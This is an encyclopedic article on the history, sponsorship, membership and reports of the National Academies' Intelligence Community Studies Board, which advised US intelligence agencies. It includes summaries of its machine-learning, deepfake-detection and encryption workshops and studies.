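# The National Academies' Intelligence Community Studies Board: Origins, Structure and Sponsorship

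## Outside science advice to US intelligence and the founding of the board, 2002 to 2017

The Intelligence Community Studies Board (ICSB) was a standing committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It brought scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research institutes into regular contact with the US intelligence agencies and helped those agencies frame questions for separate expert committees to study. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, paid for it. The board was part of the Academies' Division on Engineering and Physical Sciences until a restructuring in 2025, and by 2026 the Academies' website listed it as recently completed. No public account of its founding has been found, but the surviving project codes, contract numbers and lists of names point to 2015 as the most likely start.

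### The Academies and the agencies

President Lincoln signed an act of Congress in 1863 that set up the National Academy of Sciences as a private body to advise the nation on science. In 1916 the Academy organized the National Research Council as its operating arm, which is why older reports carry that name. An academy for engineers followed in 1964 and one for medicine in 1970. Existing members elect new ones.

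The 1863 charter imposes a duty to "advise the federal government on scientific and technical matters", according to the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015). The National Academies' undated brochure, *Intelligence Community Studies Board*, states that the Academies receive no direct federal appropriation. Congress and federal agencies fund many individual activities, and foundations, state governments, companies and private donors fund others. A board that serves one part of the government therefore depends on that part continuing to pay for its work.

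The 2015 report is a good example of the arrangement. The sponsor had a good deal of say over the question, but the committee and the Academies were responsible for the answer. In a January 2014 directive, the president asked the Director of National Intelligence whether software could help the agencies gather information on chosen targets instead of collecting communications in bulk. ODNI took the question to the Academies, and together they worked out a written charge that ruled out recommendations and any judgment on whether signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic data) was legal or worthwhile. A committee of nine, given five months, heard classified briefings, decided that nothing in them was essential to its main points, and wrote an entirely unclassified report. Twelve outside reviewers read a draft, including Michael Hayden, a former head of both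 the National Security Agency and the CIA, and Kate Martin of the Center for National Security Studies.

The customer for this advice, the US intelligence community, is a federation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community Establishment Provisions* counts 18 components. It dates the CIA to the National Security Act of 1947 and notes that some other components, such as the Office of Naval Intelligence, are older than the idea of an intelligence community. Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) by a 2004 law, and the office began full operations on 22 April 2005, according to Intelligence Community News.

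Each agency runs its own research to suit its mission. ODNI's Director for Science and Technology tries to coordinate that work and chairs a committee of the agencies' chief science officers. The brochure names the Director's office as the board's principal sponsor. ODNI also contains the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the agencies as a group.

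### Why intelligence agencies want outside scientists

A committee under the board later set out the case at length in the National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022). The committee wrote that keeping up with science was fairly simple for the United States in 1945, because most of the world's research and manufacturing was there. The war had destroyed or disrupted the competition, and many of Europe's best scientists had emigrated. That position has eroded. American companies now invest more in science and technology than the federal government does, and the rest of the world spends more on research than the United States. Computing and biology have joined the physical sciences as major fields, each with its own networks of people. Private industry leads in many areas, and in those areas the government can buy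 only what its adversaries can also buy.

If an intelligence agency misses a technological development, it may give a rival a new weapon or lose its own sources. As examples of the second danger, the committee cited the shifts in international communications from satellites to cables on the ground, from analog to digital signals, and from telephone-style circuits to the packets that carry internet traffic. Equipment for intercepting satellite links is of little use against a cable, and replacing it on a large scale takes years of preparation, so an agency needs to learn of such a change while engineers are still debating it.

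Espionage alone will not provide that kind of warning. The committee distinguished scientific and technical intelligence, the study of what foreign adversaries can do, from a broader awareness of science that includes new patents and other open information. The agencies' research budgets favor technologies close to use, which leaves less money for this broader awareness.

The agencies also cannot easily hire the scientists they need. Research teams in American universities and companies typically include non-citizens, with whom the agencies have to be careful. Background investigations can delay a new employee's start by months or years, and salaries are often well below what companies or universities offer. Some clearances require holders to submit their writing for government review for life, a heavy obligation for an academic considering a temporary post. The agencies' own science managers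 made many of these complaints to the National Academies committee and also said that contracting rules were too slow and rigid.

An intermediary can solve part of the problem by bringing in scientists who will talk to the agencies, some of them with clearances, without asking them to change jobs. The Academies are such an intermediary, so a committee of theirs has an institutional reason to favor outside advice. But a commission that Congress had set up made much the same diagnosis in 2013. By then, ODNI had already inherited and closed a scientific advisory board.

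### Advisers before the board

That earlier body was the Intelligence Science Board, chartered in August 2002 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Science Board* page, which the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood maintained. ODNI did not yet exist, so the board must have first advised someone else, presumably the Director of Central Intelligence, who led the agencies at the time. Its roughly 25 members had backgrounds ranging from physics and biology to communications and law. Their role was to offer expert advice and "unconventional thinking", give early notice of scientific advances, and build links between the agencies and working scientists. ODNI later gave the ICSB a job close to the last of these.

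In its known reports, members wrote about sharing information between agencies (2004), whether teams or individuals make better analysts (2005), and the technical problems of a national cybersecurity program (2008, available only in redacted form). The best known report is *Educing Information*, a 2006 study of interrogation. The Federation of American Scientists called it a milestone because it explained with authority that no empirical evidence justified coercive interrogation. The same article conceded that outsiders can hardly judge the board's overall value, since so little of its work is public. Even so, the board was evidently capable of independence, since it reported this finding on coercive interrogation to its government sponsors in 2006.

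James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, disbanded the Intelligence Science Board in 2010. An ODNI official described a "zero base" review in which every outside advisory board had to justify itself from scratch. Clapper wanted to replace the boards with a single Senior Advisory Group and temporary task forces, some with expiry dates. One unnamed participant in the Intelligence Science Board's studies, the only source for the figure, understood that all 20 of the Director's advisory boards would be eliminated. A spokesman denied that Clapper was rejecting science advice and said the aim was efficiency and a smaller standing bureaucracy.

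A contract with the National Academies would suit that policy because the Academies employ the staff and the sponsor can let the contract lapse. That may be part of why ODNI paid for an outside board a few years after closing its own, but no available document gives this as the reason.

ODNI was already a customer of the Academies, having sponsored *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a study of what the behavioral and social sciences could offer intelligence analysts. Cherie Chauvin, the study's director, had come to the National Research Council from the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she had supported military operations and handled liaison relationships in Japan, South Korea and Mongolia. Despite its date, the study was probably not a replacement for the Intelligence Science Board. The Academies estimate that studies of this type take 6 to 18 months, so work on this one may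 well have started before Clapper's review was over.

Congress had established by law a national commission on intelligence research and development, which published its unclassified report in 2013 under co-chairs Maurice Sonnenberg and Samantha Ravich. The commissioners interviewed research leaders inside and outside government and collected budget data from across the agencies. The first of their four findings was that the agencies were making only a "limited effort" to discover what rivals intended to do with their research, especially their non-military research. ODNI had a manager responsible for appraising scientific developments worldwide, but that office paid too little attention to private industry abroad, where many of the advances were happening.

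The other findings were about the agencies themselves, which needed better ways to share and search data, planned their research inadequately, and knew too little about the research they were already funding. The commissioners found plenty of interest in using outside expertise, but business and personnel practices made it difficult. Security and procurement rules also discouraged small firms from taking part. For basic research, much of it unclassified, the commissioners wanted the agencies to "aggressively leverage the global talent pool" and recommended more exchange with universities and laboratories and more openings for people who were not US citizens.

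None of the commission's four headline recommendations is for a board at the National Academies, and neither the ICSB's brochure nor its web page mentions the commission. The board may still have been a response to the commission's work, since the timing and the diagnosis both fit. The only visible connection is Stephanie O'Sullivan, a commission member who was among the ODNI officials who briefed the Academies' committee on bulk collection in the summer of 2014, about a year before the board's probable start. Her role is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the commission led to the board.

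### Dating the board's start

The National Academies' *Intelligence Community Studies Board* web page describes the board as ODNI's asset for the whole intelligence community but gives no founding date. The best clue to the date is a project number, DEPS-AFSB-15-08, in the web address of another copy of the page. DEPS stands for the Division on Engineering and Physical Sciences, AFSB stands for the Air Force Studies Board, an older board in that division, and 15 presumably stands for 2015.

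A later project number provides a check on this reading. The workshop that the board held on 9 and 10 August 2017, described on a National Academies project page, has the number DEPS-ICSB-17-01, in which the middle letters are the board's initials and 17 matches the year. If the same convention applied in 2015, the Academies opened the ICSB that year as a project of the Air Force Studies Board, and by 2017 the ICSB could open projects itself. This is an inference from project numbers. The Academies might also have assigned the earlier number some months before the first meeting, or after the first conversations with ODNI.

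The Air Force Studies Board was a plausible host for the ICSB. It has linked the Department of the Air Force with the Academies since 1962, according to the National Academies' *Air Force Studies Board* page, and, like the ICSB, it is a standing board funded by one part of the national security establishment. Both boards' published duties include acting as a "convening authority" and working "in coordination with" a named official at the sponsor. However, the Air Force board's page does not mention the ICSB, so the only evidence that it was the host comes from the project number and one member of its staff.

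Alan Shaw was the study director for the 2014 study of bulk collection. The study came under the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, but the National Research Council gave Shaw's affiliation as the Air Force Studies Board. The committee thanked ODNI's science and technology office, then under David Honey, for helping to make the study possible. Three years later, Shaw was director of the ICSB. *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (Casola, 2017), the proceedings of an August 2017 workshop, contains the earliest dated list of the board's members and staff found so far. The list includes Shaw, and Donald Kerr was the board's chair at the time.

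Five of Kerr's colleagues on the 15-member board in 2017 had also been involved in the earlier study. Frederick Chang and Elizabeth Rindskopf Parker had sat on the bulk collection committee, Mark Lowenthal had briefed it, Anita Jones had reviewed its draft, and William Press had helped oversee the review. Some overlap is likely among prominent figures in a small field, but given Shaw's move as well, the board seems to have grown at least partly out of the working relationship that ODNI and the Academies formed in 2014.

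The contract numbers also suggest this. ODNI paid for the bulk collection study under contract 2014-14041100003-001, and for the 2017 workshop under 2014-14041100003-012. The numbers differ only in their last three digits, which suggests one umbrella agreement from 2014 with a separate order for each piece of work. If so, the order that created the board could be one of those between the first and the twelfth. The board's web page refers to a "Persistent Engagement task", which sounds like the title of such an order.

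Web searches found no founding contract, record of a first meeting or early annual report for the board, and the surviving copy of the National Academies page for its past events lists no meetings. The board was holding workshops by August 2017, so it was founded no later than that. The earliest possible date is less certain. ODNI's 2014 study went to the computer science board, and the published report doesn't mention an intelligence board, which would be a little odd if one had already existed.

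It would not be conclusive, because ODNI continued to sponsor work elsewhere in the Academies. In November 2016 the Board on Behavioral, Cognitive, and Sensory Sciences, which belongs to a different division, was leading an ODNI-sponsored survey of what the social and behavioral sciences could contribute to intelligence analysis over the coming decade. Social Science Space's *Call for White Papers* (2016) published the survey's request for ideas. If the 2015 date is right, the ICSB had existed for at least ten months by then, and ODNI was using it alongside the Academies' other boards.

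## How the board was sponsored, staffed with members and used by the agencies

The earliest full description of the board is an undated brochure from the National Academies. It advertises the published proceedings of the August 2017 workshop, so it dates from late 2017 at the earliest. By then the board had two co-chairs, 17 other members and a list of services with delivery times. It shared projects with two other boards in the Division on Engineering and Physical Sciences, the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board and the Board on Mathematical Sciences and Analytics. All three boards are named on the title page of Casola and Ali's *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (2019), the proceedings of a workshop on attacks against machine learning.

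### Who paid and who could ask

The principal sponsor was ODNI's Director of Science and Technology, but every intelligence agency could use the board's "resources and products". An agency with a technical problem could presumably reach the Academies' experts without negotiating its own contract. That would have helped, given how much the agencies' science managers complained about contracting rules.

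ODNI seems to have kept ordering work under the apparent umbrella agreement of 2014, since the contracts for two workshops with proceedings published in 2019 are numbered 019 and 021 in the same series. The agreement was evidently with the Academies as a whole, because number 009 went to *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which another division ran. The 2022 study of the science and technology ecosystem has an unrelated contract number, 10004810, which suggests that a new agreement had replaced the old one.

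The board's statement of task on the National Academies web page lists a different ODNI officer, the Assistant Director of National Intelligence for Transformation and Innovation, as its point of coordination. The page is probably later than the brochure, because it mentions a "new forum on the revolution in intelligence affairs" that the brochure does not. No available document explains the change, but ODNI may have moved the job to another office or renamed the office.

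### The statement of task

The statement gives the board five duties. It was to be the "convening authority" for independent discussion of the agencies' main scientific themes, strategies and plans. This roughly means the Academies would call the meetings and run them under their own rules.

The board was also to govern the "Persistent Engagement task", apparently a year-round service. For this task, members annually reviewed the Intelligence Science and Technology Experts Group (ISTEG), a pool of volunteer advisers, and could help write the questions sent to it. They also recommended topics for symposia and, where appropriate, helped develop meetings of experts on particular technologies.

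The board's third duty was to suggest subjects for studies and workshops and to develop those that the intelligence community authorized. Separate committees then did the work and wrote the reports under the Academies' procedures.

The fourth duty was to meet periodically on issues that mattered to ODNI's leadership and, when appropriate, to visit the agencies' facilities. The visits were meant to keep members up to date on the agencies' requirements, technical problems and new research programs. Finally, the board was to share the results through peer-reviewed reports and through briefings for the agencies, the rest of government, the public and the press.

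The list does not include advising ODNI in the board's own name. The earlier Intelligence Science Board had published reports by its own members, including the one on interrogation, but its successor at the Academies had a more limited job, closer to that of a program committee.

### Who the members were

Members could serve two consecutive three-year terms. They had to be eligible for a TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to Top Secret material and Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that covers intelligence sources and methods. The rule required only "the ability to be cleared", so a scientist could apparently join without already holding one.

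The rule must have excluded nearly all foreign nationals, since the government rarely clears them at that level. The National Academies' *Methods for Facilitating Greater Access by Intelligence Agencies to S&T Expertise*, the project page for two workshops on strategic surprise, restricts any classified activities to US citizens with valid clearances. Committees doing unclassified work had more freedom in choosing members. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) came from a committee of 13, two of whom worked at Canadian universities.

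The board existed by the end of 2016, before the August 2017 list of members. A biography of the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, which the National Academies published for the strategic surprise project, lists him as a member from 2016. Nine of the 15 people on the 2017 list were still members in mid-2022, according to the front matter of the National Academies' ecosystem study. If the Academies enforced the six-year term limit, none of the nine can have joined much before mid-2016. That would fit a project that opened in 2015 and recruited its members the following year, though the Academies may have allowed extensions.

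Eight of the 19 members listed in the brochure worked at universities or a teaching hospital. Four were at nonprofit organizations that do research for the government: two at MITRE, one at the Institute for Defense Analyses and one at Noblis. Another four were consultants or had their own small firms. Elizabeth Rindskopf Parker had retired from the State Bar of California, and Jason Matheny of IARPA was the only serving government official. Julie Brill of Microsoft was the only member from a large commercial company, so the board had thin representation from a sector that the 2022 study described as ahead of government in many fields.

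More members had worked for the intelligence agencies than a list of their current employers would show. Mark Lowenthal had been assistant director of central intelligence for analysis and production, and Carmen Middleton had spent 33 years at the CIA, where she ran the Open Source Center, according to the National Academies' biographies of later board members. At the National Security Agency (NSA), Samuel Visner had been chief of signals intelligence programs, Richard Ledgett had been deputy director, and Frederick Chang, a computer scientist and one of the co-chairs, had directed research. Rindskopf Parker had been general counsel at both the NSA and the CIA.

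No member was working at a national laboratory, but Tomás Díaz de la Rubia of Purdue had been deputy director for science and technology at Lawrence Livermore, where he was responsible for the long-term health of the science behind a $1.6 billion research program. The other academics included Relman, who had been vice-chair of the committee that reviewed the science in the FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, and Michael Marletta, a Berkeley chemist and former president of the Scripps Research Institute. Only six of the 19 members were elected members of one of the three academies, judging by their entries in Casola and Ali.

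The board had also been moving toward intelligence insiders. Fourteen of the 19 members were on the August 2017 list, which Casola printed when Donald Kerr was chair. Four of the five newcomers, Ledgett, Matheny, Middleton and Visner, had worked for intelligence agencies or ODNI. People with that background know which questions to ask and can follow a classified briefing, but they are not quite the outside scientists the agencies found so hard to reach.

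### The connection with IARPA

Matheny's place on the board is the only documented link between the board and IARPA. Five of the board's reports from 2017 to 2022 list ODNI as the sponsor in their front matter, as does the National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on Archival Data Storage Technologies for the Intelligence Community* (2024). None of them lists IARPA as a sponsor. Since IARPA is part of ODNI, some of the money could have come from IARPA's budget under an ODNI contract, but nothing in the published acknowledgments suggests this.

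IARPA does not seem to have had a reserved seat either. Matheny became its director in August 2015 (ODNI, 2015) and stepped down three years later, when his deputy, Stacey Dixon, took over, according to Nextgov's *IARPA Gets a New Director* (2018). Two lists of the board's members published in 2019 still include Matheny, by then at Georgetown University, but not Dixon. They appear in Casola and Ali and in Johnson and Grumbling (2019), *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*. Matheny was evidently a member in his own right rather than as IARPA's director.

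It is not certain that Matheny joined the board while he was running IARPA. If the brochure's affiliations were current, the Academies produced it before he left in August 2018. The board list in the National Academies' quantum computing report, dated 2019, looks older than the brochure's, because it still includes Kerr and does not yet include Matheny, Ledgett or Middleton. But the same list places another member, Roger Mason, at the company Peraton, while the brochure places him at Noblis, his employer in 2017, which suggests that the brochure is older. At least one of the lists was therefore out of date when it appeared. If it was the brochure's, Matheny may have joined the board at about the time he left IARPA, or afterwards.

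### What an agency could order

The brochure offers four kinds of service:

| Service | Time from request | What the agency received | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts Group | 2 to 4 weeks | Individual answers, collated | No peer review; not an Academies product |
| Roundtables, forums, colloquia and expert meetings | Depends on the number of meetings | Nothing in writing | Nothing to review |
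| Workshops | 4 to 10 months | Proceedings that attribute each observation to a speaker | Outside readers comment on the draft |
| Consensus studies | 6 to 18 months | Agreed findings, conclusions and recommendations | Full peer review |

Agencies that could wait for an answer got one with more of the National Academies' authority behind it. A consensus study represents the Academies' position on the question. Workshop proceedings record only what participants said, without endorsement from the other participants or the planning committee. Answers from the Experts Group had no institutional backing.

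The workshop and consensus schedules overlap, so speed cannot have been the only reason to choose a workshop. A workshop can cover a subject on which experts disagree, because they don't have to reach agreement. It also spares the agency any formal recommendations. The schedules were estimates, and the 2022 study seems to have taken much longer. Chang, who chaired it, wrote in the preface that discussions began before anyone had heard of the virus that causes COVID-19. Pandemic restrictions then forced the committee to meet online and without classified material, and Chang conceded that the report was "more generic than we had intended".

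Meetings were the least formal arrangement. The board ran a colloquium twice a year, sponsored by ODNI, with speakers and panels from government, industry and universities on subjects such as artificial intelligence and socio-political modeling. The benefit came from taking part. No report followed, so outsiders have almost no way to judge how useful these events were.

The Academies later began offering rapid expert consultations, which the brochure does not mention. Named experts write a short paper on a narrow topic, without policy recommendations, and the Academies review it before release. The 2024 paper on data storage was one of these. The format suits an agency that wants something more dependable than a set of individual opinions but does not need a full study.

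### A question's route through the Experts Group

The Experts Group was a service that only the intelligence agencies could use, and nothing else at the Academies was like it, according to the brochure. The National Academies' flyer *Intelligence Science and Technology Experts Group* puts the group's size at more than 500 volunteers from across science, engineering and medicine.

The flyer gives no sample question, so suppose that an analyst doubts a foreign laboratory's claim about a new battery material. The analyst's agency submits the question to ODNI, which passes it to staff at the Academies. The staff send it to the volunteers, who each reply separately. The staff then compile the replies and return them word for word, with each answer attributed to its author. The process takes a few weeks.

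The analyst sees any disagreement among the experts in full because nobody edits or combines their answers. If four chemists think the claim is plausible and a fifth gives a reason why it can't be true, the analyst reads the fifth opinion as it was written, whereas a committee looking for agreement might have softened it. But the analyst has to decide who is right, and an agency that lacks the expertise to answer the question may also lack the expertise to judge the answers.

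Secrecy was probably another limit. The flyer does not require volunteers to hold clearances, so agencies presumably had to leave classified information out of their questions. Even an unclassified question can reveal what an agency is worried about. All questions went through ODNI, so it could see what the other agencies were asking. The group later shrank to a little over 200 experts and then went on hiatus, according to the National Academies' *Intelligence Science and Technology Experts Group* web page.

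### How independent the work was

ODNI's influence was greatest at the start of a project. It paid for the work, and the sponsor could specify its questions in detail. The agencies had to authorize each study, so the board could not commission one they did not want. The workshop on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity ended with a discussion of seven questions from the sponsor, according to the National Academies' proceedings. At the workshop on attacks against machine learning, David Isaacson of ODNI opened the program by describing the sponsor's expectations. The organizers then explained that speakers would identify technologies to help guide the agencies' future investments, according to the National Academies' account of the session.

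A separate committee ran each project once it was under way. Under the plan for the 2017 workshop, the Academies' leadership, not ODNI, would approve the planning committee, according to the National Academies' project page. None of the quantum computing report's 13 authors came from the board.

Other projects were less separate from the board. Chang was chair and Marletta vice chair of the 2022 study committee while both were board members, and Marletta was also the board's co-chair. Chang had earlier led the planning of the cybersecurity workshop while co-chair of the board. Three other board members, Brill, Visner and Anita Jones, helped plan the machine learning workshop. The people who discussed possible topics with ODNI could therefore later lead the work on them.

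Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on outside groups that advise the government, bars an agency from using an Academies committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled that committee. The Academies must also announce the proposed members, seek a fair balance among them and publish the final report, with exceptions for secret material. The Academies apply Section 15 to committees that give formal advice. Workshops, private meetings and Experts Group answers are not formal advice, so the law probably did little to protect their independence.

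The Academies' conflict-of-interest policy keeps anyone with a relevant conflict off a committee that writes a consensus report, unless the Academies find the conflict unavoidable and disclose it. For example, the National Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard* (2026) discloses that one committee member owns stock in Lockheed Martin, a NASA contractor. The Academies explain there that they could find nobody comparable without a conflict. As worded in that report, the policy does not mention members of a standing board who help to choose the subjects of consensus reports.

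Outside review was stricter for consensus studies than for workshops. Six of the 13 people who reviewed the proceedings of the three workshops on machine analysis, machine learning attacks and cybersecurity had served on the planning committee for the workshop they reviewed. This overlap matters less than it would for a consensus study, because the reviewers were checking a record of what speakers had said, which people who attended can do well. It is still weak outside scrutiny. In every case the reviewers' comments stayed confidential, and no reviewer saw the final draft.

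Distance from the sponsor could also leave a committee less well informed. The quantum computing committee used only unclassified sources and received no information about any country's secret programs. It acknowledged that knowledge of classified or private research might have changed its assessment. ODNI therefore received an independent judgment of the open science, and its analysts would have had to combine that judgment with whatever the agencies knew.

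At least one project also let its sponsor review the text before publication. The 2017 workshop was unclassified, but its plan required the proceedings to pass a "sponsor security review" after the Academies' own review. Checking for accidental disclosures is reasonable when the audience includes intelligence officers, but the review also gave ODNI a chance to object to the text after the outside reviewers had finished. The published proceedings do not identify any changes that ODNI requested.

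## What the board's workshops and studies produced, 2017 to 2024

The first 15 projects on the National Academies' list of the board's work consist of eight workshops, five consensus or advisory studies, a forum and a standing committee. Their subjects include machine learning, encryption, rare events of major significance, the protection of critical technologies in open research, military test ranges, and small satellites for observing the oceans. Three workshops covered climate security, one each on farming and food, cities, and Central America. The standing committee advised the State Department on unexplained health effects among US government employees and their families at overseas embassies.

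The list gives titles and types but no sponsors or partner units. ODNI may not have paid for everything on it, since one project served the State Department and another assessed Defense Department ranges. Other boards may have done much of the work on some projects.

Five publications, all sponsored by ODNI, are better documented. The board ran both the 2017 workshop on machine analysis and the encryption study without a partner, judging by their title pages. It shared the 2018 workshop on robust machine learning with the Academies' computer science and mathematics boards. It assembled the committee for the 2022 study of outside science, and its web page features the 2024 paper on data storage. No partner is named for either.

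ODNI took some questions elsewhere in the Academies. A board in another division conducted its 2019 survey of the social and behavioral sciences, which covered a group of disciplines. The ICSB's projects were mostly narrower and more technical, and none of the 15 titles is about how analysts reason. This division of labor was sensible, but it left a gap on questions about how people and machines work together.

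### Two workshops on machine learning

The first workshop took place in Washington in August 2017. More than 300 people registered to attend in person or online, according to Casola. ODNI wanted to know whether algorithms could generate and evaluate "analytic products", the information and insights that analysts deliver to their customers. The seven questions for participants covered the main obstacles, the state of research, how to measure performance now and two steps ahead, and how the government should prepare its scientific workforce.

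ODNI was also interested in legal, regulatory and cultural issues, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Statement of Task*. It got little on law or regulation, which none of the talk titles on Casola's agenda mentions. The session on privacy and ethics consisted of one talk about teaching machines social conventions. According to the agenda, a talk on what social media posts can reveal was withdrawn. Five of the six planning committee members gave talks.

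Speakers filled in tables of what machines could already do, what they might do in three to five years, and what would take longer. Rama Chellappa of the University of Maryland, who chaired the planning committee, reported that face recognition systems could confirm 91 percent of genuine matches while accepting one false match in 10,000. Anthony Hoogs of the company Kitware expected that within five years machines would recognize single actions in short video clips as well as people do, but thought complex activities in surveillance footage would take longer. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University expected defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, to take more than five years.

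In Casola's tables, Amanda Stent of Bloomberg listed conversation beyond form-filling and context-free chat as a long-term goal, and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called value alignment, the problem of getting machines to act in line with human values, unsolved outside "toy worlds". By 2026 long conversations with AI were ordinary, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic still wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

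The most useful observation for ODNI may have been about research funding. James Donlon of the National Science Foundation had searched his agency's awards and found machine learning throughout, but only a few projects on combining several kinds of source, which was what the intelligence agencies wanted to do. The foundation supplied 82 percent of federal support for basic academic research in computer science, so the agencies could not assume that universities would solve the problem unprompted. According to Casola, Devanand Shenoy of the Department of Energy said that his department was not supporting any artificial intelligence or machine learning projects.

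Ellen Voorhees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology explained that evaluation is difficult because a test has to be simple enough for researchers to see what caused the result, but realistic enough to predict how a system will do on the real task. If researchers keep using the same data, they may also tune their systems to the test. Peter Pirolli of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition asked whether it would be better to study how machines and people interact. Voorhees defended testing systems on their own but agreed that other questions were open.

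Travis Axtell, from the Pentagon's intelligence office, briefed the participants on Project Maven, a Defense Department effort to apply machine learning to imagery. By 2026, Palantir's Maven system was used on a large scale in the war on Iran, where it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026).

The National Academies' *Workshop Statement of Task* for the second workshop explains that it grew out of concerns about quality raised at the 2017 meeting. This is good evidence that ODNI made some use of the first workshop, at least in deciding what to ask next. The second workshop, held in Berkeley on 11 and 12 December 2018, covered how to tell whether machine-generated intelligence is accurate and what to do if an adversary tampers with the data that goes into it.

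David Isaacson of ODNI said there that fake videos could undermine public trust, and that the agencies already had more digital information than people could check. Matthew Turek described a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, that looked for three signs of forgery: inconsistent pixels, scenes that break the laws of physics, and other evidence that contradicts what the picture appears to show.

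Hany Farid of Dartmouth College demonstrated the physical approach with a video in which an eagle seems to snatch a child in a park. In sunlight, a straight line runs from any point on a shadow through the matching point on the object to the sun. The lines for the eagle and child were inconsistent with those for the rest of the scene, because someone had made both figures on a computer and inserted them. Each method works on only a narrow set of videos, so Farid hoped to combine many of them.

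Turek reported that detectors were improving on still images but were less mature on video, and he agreed with a participant that forgers and detectors were in an arms race. According to Casola and Ali, he thought somebody with a gaming computer could produce a convincing fake, but not yet reliably or for a chosen purpose. By October 2026, OpenAI was banning Russian operators who had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, The Record reported in "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT".

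The National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* also lists talks on getting around defenses against manipulated inputs and on explaining a model's decisions. Ruzena Bajcsy of Berkeley said that people who use a system for life-or-death decisions need to know the limits of its sensors as well as those of its algorithms. Her examples came from spinal surgery and stroke, but the advice applies equally to an analyst looking at satellite images.

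### Scenarios for the future of encryption

Encryption makes information unreadable to anyone without the right key. Intelligence agencies use it to protect their own secrets and try to defeat it to read other people's. ODNI asked the Academies how the balance between the two might shift, and the Academies produced a consensus study, *Cryptography and the Intelligence Community* (2022). Its contract number, 2020-20011300401-002, follows the same pattern as the 2014 series, so ODNI and the Academies had probably signed a new umbrella agreement in 2020.

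The study looked 10 to 20 years ahead without trying to predict what would happen. According to the National Academies, the committee had to identify the range of possible developments and recommend ways for the agencies to tell which were occurring. It also had to consider the implications for areas including digital currency, cybercrime, surveillance and covert communication.

The committee based its scenarios on three drivers: whether scientific advances were predictable or disruptive, whether systems were mature or chaotic, and how fragmented society and governance were. It sketched a series of possible worlds and chose three to explore in full. These had to be hard to plan for and different from one another, so the committee combined extreme cases of science and systems with a fragmented society, as the National Academies' chapter on scenarios explains.

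The combinations matter more than any single driver. If a mathematician breaks a widely used cipher, companies that maintain their software well can replace the cipher fairly quickly, but companies running old systems that nobody fully understands could have their data exposed for years.

Scenarios that a committee chooses for their difficulty are not necessarily the most likely, so an agency can't use them to estimate probabilities. The emphasis on fragmentation also makes the study less useful to a planner who expects governments to cooperate.

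The committee judged that stateful digital signatures based on hash functions were already practical and would remain secure against large quantum computers, according to the National Academies' findings chapter. A digital signature shows who sent a file and that nobody has altered it. A hash function reduces the file to a short fingerprint, and "stateful" means that the signer has to keep track of which keys have been used, because reusing one could let somebody forge a signature. The agencies therefore had a working solution to one part of the quantum problem, although tracking keys made it slightly inconvenient.

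Anthropic later reported in "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" (July 2026) that its AI model, working with one researcher for 60 hours, had found an attack on HAWK, a different kind of quantum-resistant signature. The attack effectively halved the key strength of the scheme, a candidate US standard that had survived two years of expert review.

### The 2022 study of outside science

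The committee that studied how agencies could make better use of outside science had 18 members, two of whom resigned. Kathleen Fisher of Tufts University left in October 2021 and Lisa Porter of the company LogiQ in May 2022. The National Academies' front matter gives no reasons for the resignations.

ODNI gave the committee a very broad charge, with four topics that it "may" address, such as basic perceptions of the nation's research system. The committee did not try to address three of them in depth. With ODNI's agreement, it concentrated on how the agencies could coordinate their research spending and benefit more from research elsewhere in government, in American universities and companies, and abroad.

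The committee drew on two workshops in 2021, discussions with more than 20 experts, and staff interviews with the agencies' science managers. The interview results were unclassified but restricted, so readers have to rely on the committee's account of them. The committee's lack of information about particular agency projects, budgets or expected gaps, reported in the National Academies' introduction, is a serious handicap for a study of how to spend research money.

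At the first workshop, held online on 19 April 2021, Eliahu Niewood of MITRE complained that agencies write requirements of more than 100 pages, which leave a contractor no room to experiment. He wanted them to publish specific, measurable problems in unclassified form so that outsiders could try to solve them. Randy Katz of Berkeley, which does no classified research, had turned away several million dollars in potential awards because their terms would have limited international students' participation. The study committee also heard from one of its own members, Bernard Meyerson of IBM, who spoke on the industry panel, according to the National Academies' proceedings.

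Pandemic restrictions also weakened the study. Chang, its chair, blamed the report's generic character on shallower exchanges with speakers and among members. The committee also had to take account of a January 2021 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that made more than 100 recommendations on similar subjects. The committee agreed with many of them and treated its own report partly as a supplement, with more attention to science outside the agencies.

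The committee's main recommendation was that ODNI consider appointing a chief technology and innovation officer who would report to the Director of National Intelligence. ODNI's existing Director for Science and Technology worked on American capabilities and reported to one deputy, while two smaller offices that followed foreign science reported to another. The committee thought this split kept ODNI from forming a complete picture, according to the National Academies' chapter on the proposal.

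The new officer would coordinate the study of foreign science, send liaison officers to laboratories and companies, and set standards for testing new technology. If a major system failed, the Director could ask the officer to lead the inquiry. The committee was content for ODNI either to create a new post or to expand the existing one. The think tank had already proposed something similar, and the CIA had announced its own chief technology officer in October 2021. One committee member, Anthony Vinci, had held that title at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

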